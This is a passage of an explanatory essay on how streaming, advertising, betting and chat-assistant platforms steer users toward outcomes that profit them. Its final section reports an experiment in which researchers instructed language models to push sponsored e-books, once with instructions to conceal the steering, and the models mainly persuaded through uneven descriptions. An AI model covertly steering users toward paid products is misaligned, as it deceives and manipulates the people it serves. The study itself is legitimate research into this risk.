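where t measures how much listeners mind a poor mix. Because of the square, they barely mind small departures from their ideal but strongly dislike large ones.

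Suppose B charges Δ more than A for a full month of listening. The platform then saves money whenever it replaces some of B's music with A's. It can do this at the same fee until the subscription is worth no more to listeners than they pay for it. Beyond that point, it has to lower the fee. The platform profits most by raising A's share by Δ/(Δ + 2t) for most listeners and reducing the fee by tΔ²/(Δ + 2t)².

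For example, suppose the ideal mix is worth £12 a month and t is £4. A month of A's music costs the platform £6 in royalties and a month of B's costs £8, so Δ is £2. The platform raises A's share by 2/(2 + 8), or 20 percentage points. A subscriber who wants half their music from A gets 70 percent from A. The fee falls by 16p to £11.84, while royalties fall by an average of 36p, so the platform gains 20p per subscriber.

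Subscribers do not lose overall in this example, because the lower fee exactly compensates most of them for the worse mix and leaves those who like A's music most slightly better off. But this result depends on listeners knowing about the bias before they subscribe. If they did not, the platform could keep charging £12 for a mix worth £11.84, and it would have less reason to limit the bias to 20 points.

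Listeners can also limit the bias by choosing music themselves. If making a playlist takes effort worth only 4p to them, the platform can raise A's share by at most 10 points before they stop following its recommendations.

The model is more worrying for artists when the labels set their own royalties. If the platform always plays each listener's ideal mix, it needs both labels, and between them they can demand the whole £12. If it can steer listeners, each label has a reason to undercut the other, and both royalties fall to t, or £4. Because the royalties are then equal, the platform has no reason to bias its recommendations. Listeners hear exactly what they want, and an audit of the recommendations would find nothing wrong, but the labels have lost two-thirds of their income because the platform could have steered listeners away from them.

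However, the bias persists if the platform owns label A. The platform pays no royalties for A's music and £8 for B's, and it raises A's share by 50 points. The subscription fee falls to £11.

Real royalties are more complicated than this. Spotify, for instance, pays rightsholders by a formula rather than a fixed sum per stream, as Prospect magazine notes in a review of Liz Pelly's book *Mood Machine*. Spotify's savings from replacing one song with another therefore depend on its contracts.

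### Discovery Mode

Spotify also lets labels and artists create such a cost difference. Under its Discovery Mode, announced in 2020, they can select songs for promotion in return for lower royalties. Spotify charges no upfront fee but keeps 30 percent of the recording royalties from all streams of a selected song in the parts of the service where the programme applies. These include Radio, Autoplay and personalised mixes based on an artist, mood, decade or genre, according to Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts*.

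The commission also covers streams that would have happened without the promotion. A song with 10,000 streams a month in these settings needs about 14,300, or 43 percent more, to earn the same as before. Accepting less may be worthwhile if new listeners later seek out the song elsewhere, where Spotify charges no commission. Bloomberg's Ashley Carman, quoted in Chorus.fm's *How Spotify’s Tool Went From ‘Payola’ Accusations to Widespread Use*, reports that the programme has become a critical part of many marketing strategies.

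Labels may join Discovery Mode mainly because their rivals might. *Dance to My Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) models a platform that already favours the cheaper of two labels. The other label can reverse this bias by offering a discount through the programme, so the favoured label accepts a discount too and pays for an advantage it used to have for free. A label gains from the programme if it gets promotion that would otherwise have been unprofitable for the platform. Small labels could be in either position.

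The model predicts that listeners get a worse selection of background music and so have to put more effort into choosing songs themselves. It separates background listening from actively picking a song, which helps in judging the flat-fee argument. People can skip any song, but someone who puts on a mood mix while cooking has chosen not to think about each one.

Spotify says in its guide to recommendations, updated in March 2026, that it puts listener satisfaction first. Discovery Mode makes a song more likely to appear but does not guarantee it, and Spotify says it recommends only songs that listeners will probably enjoy. If listeners do not engage with a promoted song, Spotify takes that into account later. Spotify admits that the cost of a song and the company's own earnings can affect what it recommends, but it does not disclose how much weight it gives them.

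Spotify also doesn't show listeners which songs are in the programme. Pelly reported in a February 2025 Guardian article, reposted by Starlight PR, that there was no sign of any plan to label them. Subscribers can learn only that some songs may be sponsored, whereas shoppers can see which products are marked "Sponsored". Listeners can turn off Autoplay or reject individual songs, but none of the controls listed in the guide removes commercial considerations from the ranking.

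### A lawsuit over a few dollars

In November 2025 a subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued Spotify, accusing it of deceiving its users. The complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), compares Discovery Mode to payola, the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play songs. Capolongo says she prefers music outside the mainstream and subscribed for playlists that Spotify advertised as "made just for you", but kept hearing artists such as Drake and Justin Bieber.

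Spotify called the case "nonsense" (Legal Newsline) and said it rested on "misunderstandings" of how Discovery Mode works (Complete Music Update, 2025). In January 2026 it told the court that the allegations were false and that the complaint identified nothing misleading, according to the music site mxdwn.

No court has decided who is right. In April, federal judge Koeltl sent the dispute to private arbitration because Capolongo had agreed to arbitrate in Spotify's terms of use (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). The terms also rule out class actions, so the judge dismissed the claims on behalf of other subscribers. Capolongo put her own damages at roughly $5 to $21, while the arbitration filing fee is $215, although the arbitrator can make the losing side pay the costs. A loss this small gives subscribers little reason to pursue a claim alone, even if millions have one.

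It is also unclear whether Discovery Mode explains what Capolongo heard. Popular songs might appear often because many people like them. *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) cites earlier research that found Spotify's playlists favoured independent labels, but this does not settle the matter, since Discovery Mode does not apply to the playlists that Spotify's editors compile. The Texas attorney general has begun a separate investigation into whether Spotify and other services take payments to promote artists.

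Discovery Mode is misleading by Grisse's standard if payment secretly dominates a selection that listeners expect to reflect their tastes. Spotify's account suggests that payment does not dominate, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing how the system weights each factor. A general warning in the terms of use seems a weak answer to listeners who have read "made just for you" in the app.

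### Stock music in the background

Spotify may also be able to save money on playlists its editors compile. In *The Ghosts in the Machine*, Pelly (2025) investigated rumours that the company was filling popular playlists with stock music by little-known or invented "ghost artists". She reported that Spotify had partnerships with production companies whose music cost it less, and that employees worked to place these tracks on playlists.

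Playlists for sleeping or studying are well suited to replacing ordinary tracks with cheaper stock music, because listeners rarely check who is playing. In an invented example, an ordinary track costs the service 0.4p per play and a stock track costs 0.2p. If stock music replaces 500 of one listener's plays each month, the service saves £1 a month.

Spotify says in its guide that its editors place music where it is likely to appeal most to fans. It also says that the cost of content may influence recommendations, which is consistent with Pelly's report but does not confirm the details. If the report is right, a listener who thinks the playlist is an editor's choice of the best piano music has a false belief, even if the music is pleasant. On Noggle's account, a company that relied on this belief to cut its costs would be acting manipulatively.

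### Do video services favour their own productions?

Netflix has less reason than Spotify to prefer cheap content at any given moment. Drugov and Jeon note that Netflix licenses other companies' films and series for fixed fees over set periods. Promoting its own series instead therefore does not reduce what it pays for those licenses during those periods.

A subscription service could reduce the next licence fee it pays a studio by recommending its own series more often. In Drugov and Jeon's model, subscribers do not know at first whether the service's own content or the studio's suits them better, and they learn partly from what the service recommends. If it recommends its own series more often, more subscribers come to believe that those series suit them. The service would then lose less if it dropped the studio's content, so it can negotiate a lower fee.

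The service also has a reason to favour the studio's content. If most people would expect to prefer that content, recommending it more often makes the whole subscription seem more valuable, and the service can charge more for it later. A service with strong bargaining power keeps most of this gain. In the model, if the service's own productions are the better match for only 30 percent of subscribers, it favours them when its bargaining power is below about 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1, and favours the studio's content when its power is higher. As its own productions improve, the service becomes more likely to favour them.

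There is little evidence of what video services actually do. Drugov and Jeon say that Netflix is known for promoting its original content, and Bourreau and Gaudin cite a report that it recommended its series *House of Cards* to most subscribers regardless of what they had watched before. Neither observation shows that subscribers got worse recommendations. The series was one of Netflix's most successful productions, so a system designed only to serve viewers might also have recommended it widely.

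### What subscribers and artists lose

A subscriber usually loses a little quality or variety. In a catalogue of 100 million tracks, many songs would suit a given moment almost equally well, so a service can choose a cheaper one without the listener losing much. People who rely on recommendations to discover music have more to lose, because they may never hear of the artists they would have liked most. A poor film recommendation can also waste more time than a poor song recommendation, since it may take half an hour to realise the film is not worth finishing.

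The choice between near-tied songs matters to artists because a tiny advantage can decide which one plays for millions of people. Calvano and colleagues cite evidence that being on a popular Spotify playlist substantially affects how often people stream a song. An artist can lose that audience to a cheaper rival or keep it by accepting 30 percent less. Ormosi and Savani warned the UK competition authority that biased recommendations could keep some music companies out of the market and make listeners' tastes more uniform. If so, subscribers might eventually lose more than they do from any single playlist, because some music would no longer be worth making.

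### Subscriptions with extras and advertising

A flat fee protects subscribers less when the service also sells things separately. If a film service rents out new releases for an extra £5, it has a reason to place them above films that the subscription covers. Spotify's guide gives the example of recommending a book to someone who has listened to a podcast with its author. If the subscription includes the book, the listener risks only some time, but if the book costs extra, the recommendation is a sales pitch, much like an accessory suggested on a shop's product page.

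Extras can also change what artists earn without changing the recommendations. In the United States, services pay songwriters and publishers a lower royalty rate for music sold in a bundle with other products. Spotify reclassified its Premium subscription as a bundle in March 2024 because it included audiobooks. *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says* (Boles, 2026) reports an estimate from a column in The Ankler that this has saved Spotify about $592 million. The organisation that collects these royalties is challenging the change in court, but *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (Hypebot, 2026) says a ruling reported in September left Spotify's position intact for now. Because the lower rate applies to all songs, it does not by itself give Spotify a reason to favour one over another.

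Advertising weakens the flat-fee argument more directly, because the service again earns more when people watch for longer. Suppose a cheaper streaming subscription includes advertisements that bring in 5p per hour. A subscriber who watches 60 hours a month instead of 30 brings in an extra £1.50 a month. The service then has much the same incentive as a company running a free feed to start the next episode before the viewer has decided whether to keep watching.

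## What happens when advertising systems know a person's weaknesses?

Advertising pays for most free feeds and part of the cost of cheaper streaming subscriptions. An advertisement in a feed usually has to win an auction, held in a fraction of a second for each space and each person. Advertisers often bid for a result, such as a purchase or a loan application, and the platform predicts how likely each person is to produce it. People who are in debt or who struggle to stop gambling may be especially likely to respond to some advertisements. That makes them valuable to the platform, even if its system has no information about why they respond.

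### How an advertisement wins its place

Meta publicly describes its auction in roughly these terms:

score = bid × predicted chance of response + quality adjustment

The quality adjustment raises the scores of advertisements that people seem to like and lowers the scores of those they hide or report, and the advertisement with the highest score wins.

Suppose a lender bids £20 for each loan application and a shop bids £4 for each kettle sold. People often hide loan advertisements, so the platform deducts 1p from the lender's score.

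| | Loan: chance of response | Loan: score | Kettle: chance of response | Kettle: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 0.1% | 2p − 1p = 1p | 1% | 4p |
| User prone to apply for loans | 0.5% | 10p − 1p = 9p | 1% | 4p |

The typical user sees the ad for the kettle, and the user who is prone to apply for loans sees the ad for the loan. If the winning advertiser pays just enough to beat the runner-up, the shop pays 1p on average to reach the first user, while the lender pays 5p to reach the second. The platform therefore earns five times as much from the user who is prone to apply for loans.

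A user who is shown a loan advertisement might be a landlord who wants to renovate a kitchen or a tenant who is three months behind on the rent. If both have a 0.5 percent chance of applying, the ad auction treats them identically. The auction's adjustment for ad quality doesn't help much, because it reflects how people react to the advertisement. A desperate tenant may be glad to see it, and the platform may never learn how the loan turned out.

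### Do targeted advertisements serve people on average?

People click more often on targeted advertisements than on others, but *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, by Acquisti, points out that this mainly tells us about the effort of searching. It doesn't show whether people end up better off, which also depends on the price and the seller. Higher click rates are therefore not enough to support the usual defence of targeting, that relevant advertisements save people time and money.

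*Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2023) reports two online experiments comparing products from advertisements people had seen with alternatives, including competing products from ordinary search results. According to Digital Content Next's *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers* (2023), the 489 participants in the first experiment knew less about the sellers in the advertisements and thought the advertised products were lower in quality and more expensive than the alternatives. Digital Content Next has an interest in this result because it represents publishers, which compete with the big platforms for advertising money.

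The journalist Julia Angwin reported in the New York Times that products advertised to people cost roughly 10 percent more on average than products the same people could find by searching. The advertised products were also more than twice as likely to come from sellers with poor ratings from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about companies.

This is good evidence that clicking on an advertisement is a poor way to buy something people could easily search for. It is weaker evidence about products they wouldn't have thought to look for, since without the advertisement they might have bought nothing. An unfamiliar seller can also be a small company with a useful product and no other way to reach customers.

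Other experiments have found little effect either way. In one, Facebook showed no advertisements to a small random group of users for years. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked over 53,000 people, some from this group and some who saw advertisements as usual, how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Either people barely mind the advertisements, or the useful ones make up for the annoying ones. Several of the researchers worked for Meta. In a smaller experiment, blocking search and display advertisements had no significant effect on what shoppers paid, how long they searched or how satisfied they were.

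In theory, targeted advertising can help or hurt consumers. Bird and Neeman (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy on Market Structure and Prices*, model a market in which sellers can reach buyers through both targeted advertisements and search. In their model, privacy protection that prevents this targeting hurts consumers if sellers charge different prices in the two channels and helps them if the prices are the same.

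On average, then, targeted advertising seems to do most people neither much good nor much harm. But as with personalised prices, an average can hide large losses for a small group, such as those who lose their savings to a fake investment scheme.

### Meta's income from scams

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to one document, Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these advertisements. The articles appear in full on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

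According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system is designed to match advertisements to users' interests. A click on a fake investment offer raises the predicted chance of another click, which helps the next fake offer win its auction. This is the clearest documented case of an advertising system finding people with a weakness without being designed to.

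Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems predicted with at least 95 percent certainty that they were committing fraud. Meta charged likely scammers below that threshold more to win ad auctions. It called these surcharges "penalty bids", and its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. After Meta introduced them, its tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

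A penalty of this kind could still leave the most susceptible people exposed. Suppose a suspected scam scores 4p for a cautious user and 10p for someone who has clicked on similar offers, while an honest advertisement scores 3p for both. A 2p penalty reduces the scam's scores to 2p and 8p, so the cautious user now sees the honest advertisement but the other user still sees the scam. Total scam advertising falls, as Meta reported, but the remaining scam advertisements go to the people most likely to lose money. It is not publicly known whether this happened on Meta's platforms.

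Stone said the documents gave a "selective view" of Meta's approach. He called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said Meta had reduced users' reports of scam advertisements by 58 percent in 18 months and had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

Even if the true share was half the estimate, Meta would have earned about $8 billion a year from prohibited advertising. The documents suggest that this income affected how strictly the company enforced its rules. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take measures that would cost more than 0.15 percent of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

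Meta reduced the problem in China when it tried. In 2024, about 19 percent of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. According to Stone, Meta had always intended the team to be temporary.

The scammers, not Meta, set out to deceive people. But once Meta knew that its system showed more scams to people who had already clicked on them, letting this continue would be reckless by Marcia Baron's standard.

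### Marketing to a problem gambler

Scams are illegal, but betting is legal, and most customers can bet without serious harm. The more difficult question is therefore whom a company should encourage to bet.

A British man known in court as RTM, a former problem gambler, sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of his data between 2017 and 2019. He argued that the company's targeted marketing had led him to gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. The case revealed that the company held around 500 continuously updated data points on each person it tracked, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*.

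The company used such data to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer is likely to do next. One model estimated how likely customers who bet on sports before matches were to bet during them, so the marketing team knew whom to encourage. Another flagged "abnormally high activity customers" for better offers, as Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes. Such activity is also one of the more obvious signs of a gambling problem.

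The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be those most at risk of harm. Suppose a bookmaker has 1,000 customers, 50 of whom have a gambling problem, and, without using any measure of addiction, it sends a bonus to the 50 customers it expects to lose the most money. If 20 of the recipients have a gambling problem, then problem gamblers make up 5 percent of the customers but 40 percent of the recipients.

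Sky Betting's marketing models used data on RTM's behaviour, but its safeguards to stop marketing to high-risk customers depended on how much money they lost. The High Court found that these safeguards never applied to RTM, because the financial triggers were set at levels that a man of his modest means could not have reached.

On 23 January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM, holding that his gambling problem had impaired his autonomy so much that he had not validly consented to the cookies, profiling or marketing. The Court of Appeal's summary of its 21 April decision, *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), explains why it overturned this ruling on all five grounds of appeal. The court held that consent depends on what a person does and how the company asks, not on the person's state of mind. If someone takes a clear action, such as ticking a box, in response to a request that meets the legal standards,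 the company does not have to prove that the person was capable of a fully autonomous choice.

The Court of Appeal also held that the High Court was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing. The Court of Appeal accepted that the company had placed cookies, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. But it has not been established that the marketing relied on the cookies, or that it caused his losses. When the UK's data protection regulator reprimanded Sky Betting in 2024 over a later use of advertising cookies, it found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

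The Court of Appeal's reasoning is understandable, since no company can check the state of mind of everyone who ticks a box. But it means consent can be legally valid without the autonomy it is meant to protect. Lord Justice Warby suggested another route for such claims, in remarks that do not bind later courts. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026) reports him saying that it might be unfair to process someone's data if the company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised their ability to choose.

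The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court, and on 28 September 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal in part (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026).

A claim against the betting company Betfair also centred on what the company knew. Ann-Marie Ashton argued that Betfair had failed to identify and respond to her husband Luke's gambling, and that this had contributed to his death. The High Court dismissed her claim in November 2026. Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, quotes a lawyer who thinks the ruling mainly narrows when a company counts as having known about a customer's disorder. If liability depends on what a company actually knows, a company that predicts which customers will bet more has a reason not to predict which of them have a disorder. Holding companies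 liable for what they "should have known", in Warby's phrase, would weaken that incentive.

### Credit for people who need it

Companies have also deliberately compiled lists of people who are short of money. A 2013 report by the staff of a US Senate committee found that data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, were selling marketers lists of consumers grouped under names such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". These lists have legitimate uses, such as advertising cheaper products, but they also make it easy for a lender to find people who will accept bad terms.

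Credit Karma, an American company that shows people their credit scores for free, recommends credit cards and loans to its members. In a 2022 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission said the company had more than 2,500 data points on its members, including information on their credit and income. Credit Karma told many members they were "pre-approved" for a card. Lenders then rejected almost a third of the people who applied for these offers. Those people had wasted their time, and in many cases the application also lowered their credit score.

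The commission said Credit Karma had tested different wordings and found that people were more likely to click on "pre-approved" than on "excellent odds". The company kept using the more effective phrase. It agreed to pay $3 million to settle the case, but said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations.

This was mainly deception, since the commission objected to a false statement rather than to the targeting. Deception and targeting can reinforce each other, however. People who worry about rejection have the most reason to click on "pre-approved", and a lender is probably more likely to turn them down. The phrase will do well in a test that counts only clicks because it attracts these people.

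Many members had come to the site to check their credit. By Karina Grisse's reasoning, this made them better prepared for an offer than someone reading the news, but being prepared does not help much if the offer contains a false promise.

### Offers inside games

Many free games earn most of their money from a small share of players, who buy extra lives, costumes or stronger characters. Some games sell loot boxes, which contain random prizes. A player might pay £2 for a box with a 1 percent chance of a rare character. Getting the character takes 100 boxes on average, which cost £200, and about 37 percent of players who buy 100 boxes will not get it.

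In a 2021 paper, James Close and colleagues reanalysed surveys of loot box buyers. They found the top 5 percent of spenders accounted for about half of the money spent. Heavy spenders tended to have more symptoms of problem gambling, but were not notably richer than other buyers. The surveys can't show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them. Either way, a game company that looks for its most profitable players will find many problem gamblers among them.

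Microsoft sells game developers a service called PlayFab that lets them group players by behaviour and past spending and show each group a different shop. A developer could offer a cheap starter pack to people who have never paid and expensive bundles to those who spend the most. This practice is common and often harmless. Outsiders generally can't see whether developers time offers to moments when a player is frustrated or has just lost.

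Patents show that companies have considered going further. In 2017 the games company Activision received a patent for a system that could match players in ways that encourage purchases. For example, it might match a beginner against an expert using a weapon that the beginner could buy. The patent doesn't show that the system was ever used, and Activision said that it was exploratory and had not been used in any game.

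Regulators have so far had more success acting against misleading prices and odds than against personalisation. In January 2025 the developer of *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of misleading players, including children, about what loot box prizes cost and the odds of winning them. The game sold the boxes through several layers of virtual currency, which made it hard for anyone to work out what a prize cost in dollars. This probably did the most harm to players who already found it hard to stop.

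### Can advertisers target a mood?

In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on an internal Facebook document, written for a large bank, about the emotions of young users in Australia and New Zealand. According to the newspaper, the document said Facebook could tell from posts, photos and other activity when teenagers felt "stressed", "insecure" or "worthless", and when they needed "a confidence boost".

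Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that it used anonymous, aggregated data, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. The document is good evidence that Facebook studied teenagers' emotions and described the results to an advertiser, but it does not show that any teenager saw an advertisement because she felt insecure.

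Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had let advertisers know when teenagers felt worthless or helpless. She said that a girl who deleted a selfie might then see an advertisement for a beauty product. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". No published audit or court finding has established whether her account is accurate.

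Some experiments have matched advertisements to people's inferred personality, which changes more slowly than mood. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues published experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people on Facebook. The researchers inferred people's extraversion or openness to experience from the pages they liked, and matched the wording of advertisements to these traits. In one experiment, matched advertisements for cosmetics led to about 50 percent more purchases than mismatched ones.

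Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's system had decided which members of each audience saw each advertisement. If it showed the matched version to people who were more likely to buy anyway, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of the wording. The automated selection that makes targeting effective therefore makes its effects hard for researchers to measure.

Some companies openly sell a milder form of emotional targeting. In 2018 the New York Times began to let advertisers choose articles by the emotions its model predicted they would evoke. This requires no information about the reader, who may not feel the predicted emotion. It is much like advertising holidays beside a cheerful travel story, and a reader can easily see the connection.

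Software may also be poor at recognising feelings. In a 2019 review of research on facial expressions, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl less than a third of the time when angry, and often scowl when they are not. But an advertising system does not need to recognise an emotion to profit from it. If people who scroll quickly at 2 a.m. buy more meditation apps, the system can learn to show them more advertisements for those apps without representing stress at all, and the company could truthfully say that it doesn't target people by mood.

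### Why nobody has to ask for vulnerable people

An advertising system can select people by sensitive characteristics that the advertiser did not specify. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook and gave the system the same target audience for each. Of the people their advertisements reached, 90 percent were male for lumber industry jobs and 85 percent were female for supermarket cashier jobs. The system had apparently predicted who would respond and delivered the advertisements accordingly.

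The same test would be harder to run for debt or addiction, because researchers can't easily find out which users have these problems. The mechanism is the same, though. If people in debt respond more to loan advertisements, and their debts show up in their clicks, searches or hours of use, a system that predicts responses will show them those advertisements more often.

Removing sensitive data would not reliably prevent this. A platform could delete every record of a user's debts and still have signals that predict a loan application. It might even need more sensitive data to recognise that a response comes from distress. Sky Betting, for example, would have needed to know more about RTM's finances to see that losses that would be moderate for a typical customer were ruinous for him.

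Advertisers can instead change what they pay for. In the earlier auction, the lender bid £20 for each application, whether it came from the landlord or from the tenant who was behind on the rent. Suppose the lender now bids £20 for each loan that someone takes out and repays on time. If 95 percent of applicants like the landlord would do so, but only 40 percent of those like the tenant, the loan's score becomes 8.5p for the landlord and 3p for the tenant. The tenant then sees the ad for the kettle, which scores 4p. But a lender that earns much of its income from late fees would have no reason to bid this way.

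## Do chat assistants and buying agents steer more strongly than lists?

An advertising system has to infer from clicks and searches that somebody might want a loan. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT often has more information, because people describe their problems to it in their own words. On a shop's page, the ranking determines the order, sellers write the descriptions and labels mark the paid positions, but in a chat a single language model can interpret the question, choose the products, describe them and respond to the shopper's doubts. A company could use each of these steps to sell more of certain products without showing anything the shopper would recognise as an advertisement.

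The best evidence so far suggests that the chat format alone does not steer people much more than a list does. In a large experiment, sponsored products gained little from appearing first in a conversation but gained a great deal when the researchers told the model to promote them.

### Which assistants carry advertising?

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to some American users on 9 February 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It reported that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by late August (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). In October it extended the ads to 89 countries and said that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). Only adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see the ads. Free users can turn them off, but then get fewer messages and features.

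The labelled advertisements appear below ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a separate system chooses them, advertisers cannot influence the answers, and by default the chat model cannot see which advertisement a user is looking at. The advertising system considers the topic and intent of the conversation, the advertisers' bids and, if the user allows it, past chats. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that this system uses its own language model to infer what the user wants from several messages.

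If the system works as OpenAI describes, a kettle maker can buy an ad below the answer but can't pay to change the answer itself. The ad is then more like a sponsored search result than paid advice, although the system may have far more information about what the user wants than a search engine does.

Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In October 2026 it announced that it would expand them to ten more countries and start showing them to American users after follow-up questions (Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, describes a conversation in which rows of sponsored phones and cases followed two of the answers. Google has promised clear labels, but it seems to have tested a layout that mixes sponsored products with others. Schwartz (2026), in *Google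 AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, could not tell from screenshots whether the items under "All products" were sponsored. In December, Google was preparing to bring ads to its Gemini assistant, according to Adegbola (2026), in *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*.

Anthropic, by contrast, promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT now has ads* (2026).

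OpenAI is also testing advertisements that users can click to chat with a "Sponsored Agent" paid for by the advertiser, as OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes. According to a Korean news report, 최 (2026), *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, OpenAI clearly labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. The experiment also tested whether such a label protects people.

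### Choosing an e-book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers secretly picked one in five of the displayed books at random to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others chatted with one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which showed them a row of books.

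The chat had four versions. In the first, sponsored books appeared at the start of the row, but the model described all books neutrally. In the second, the model had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third kept these instructions but added a warning and "Sponsored" labels. In the fourth, the model had instructions to hide what it was doing.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
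|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Most participants scored zero, the score given to anyone who noticed no bias. With open persuasion, only 22.3 percent noticed any bias, but the books they named were usually sponsored.

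The difference between search and neutral chat was small enough to be due to chance. Persuasion added 34 percentage points, and the five models did not differ significantly. A company that replaces its search page with a chat therefore does not necessarily steer its customers more, but it could do so by making the chat persuasive.

The comparison with search probably overstates somewhat how much more strongly chat steers people. In this experiment, putting sponsored books first on the search page had no clear effect, perhaps because readers enjoy browsing for books. Position mattered more in Expedia's hotel lists, so persuasion might not triple the sponsored share where people usually take one of the first few results.

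The models persuaded readers mostly by describing the books unevenly. They wrote at length and with enthusiasm about sponsored books, often relating them to what the reader had said, and described the others briefly or with reservations. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model was more lukewarm about the others, but this is only a correlation, since the researchers did not vary the techniques themselves. Outright false claims were rare, so checking each sentence for accuracy would have caught little of the steering.

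Labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could have missed a modest effect. They also tested the labelled version on a separate group a few weeks later, which makes the comparison less reliable. But the labels and warning did not remove most of the influence. The researchers suspect that people saw that a book was sponsored without realising that this was also why the model recommended it so strongly.

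This result complicates the view that manipulation has to be hidden. It is at least doubtful that the labelled chat manipulated people under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, since it told them in advance that it would promote some of the books. Yet it steered nearly as many of them as the unlabelled chat did. OpenAI's Sponsored Agents are probably closest to the labelled chat, except that their users have chosen to talk to a particular business and presumably expect a sales pitch.

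### Did the readers lose anything?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept the book, and the differences between versions were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had convinced participants, since people who had merely given in would have taken the money.

That is some evidence against serious harm, but the test can miss moderate losses. Suppose a reader would get $3 worth of enjoyment from the book she would otherwise have chosen, but only $2 worth from the promoted one. She would keep either book if offered $1 for it, so the test shows no difference even though she gets $1 less enjoyment after being steered. The test also relies on people's judgement of the book, which the model's promotion was meant to change. In the song experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues, inflated ratings raised what people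 would pay without making the songs any better.

People in the chat groups were more satisfied with the experience than those who used search, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it within a month. The researchers did not measure whether participants later enjoyed the book. Because of logistical problems, they eventually paid participants the price of the book instead of delivering it, but participants did not know this when they chose.

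The design also limited how much the study could harm readers. The researchers drew the catalogue from lists of popular titles and chose the sponsored books at random among those that matched a reader's request, so these were on average as good as the others. Readers also paid nothing for the books. A real shop would have a reason to promote the products that earn it the most. If persuasion worked equally well for a €60 kettle that was no better than a €25 one, about 39 more shoppers in every 100 would buy the expensive kettle, and together they would overpay by about €1,360. People may be harder to persuade when they are spending their own money, which Salvi and colleagues did not test.

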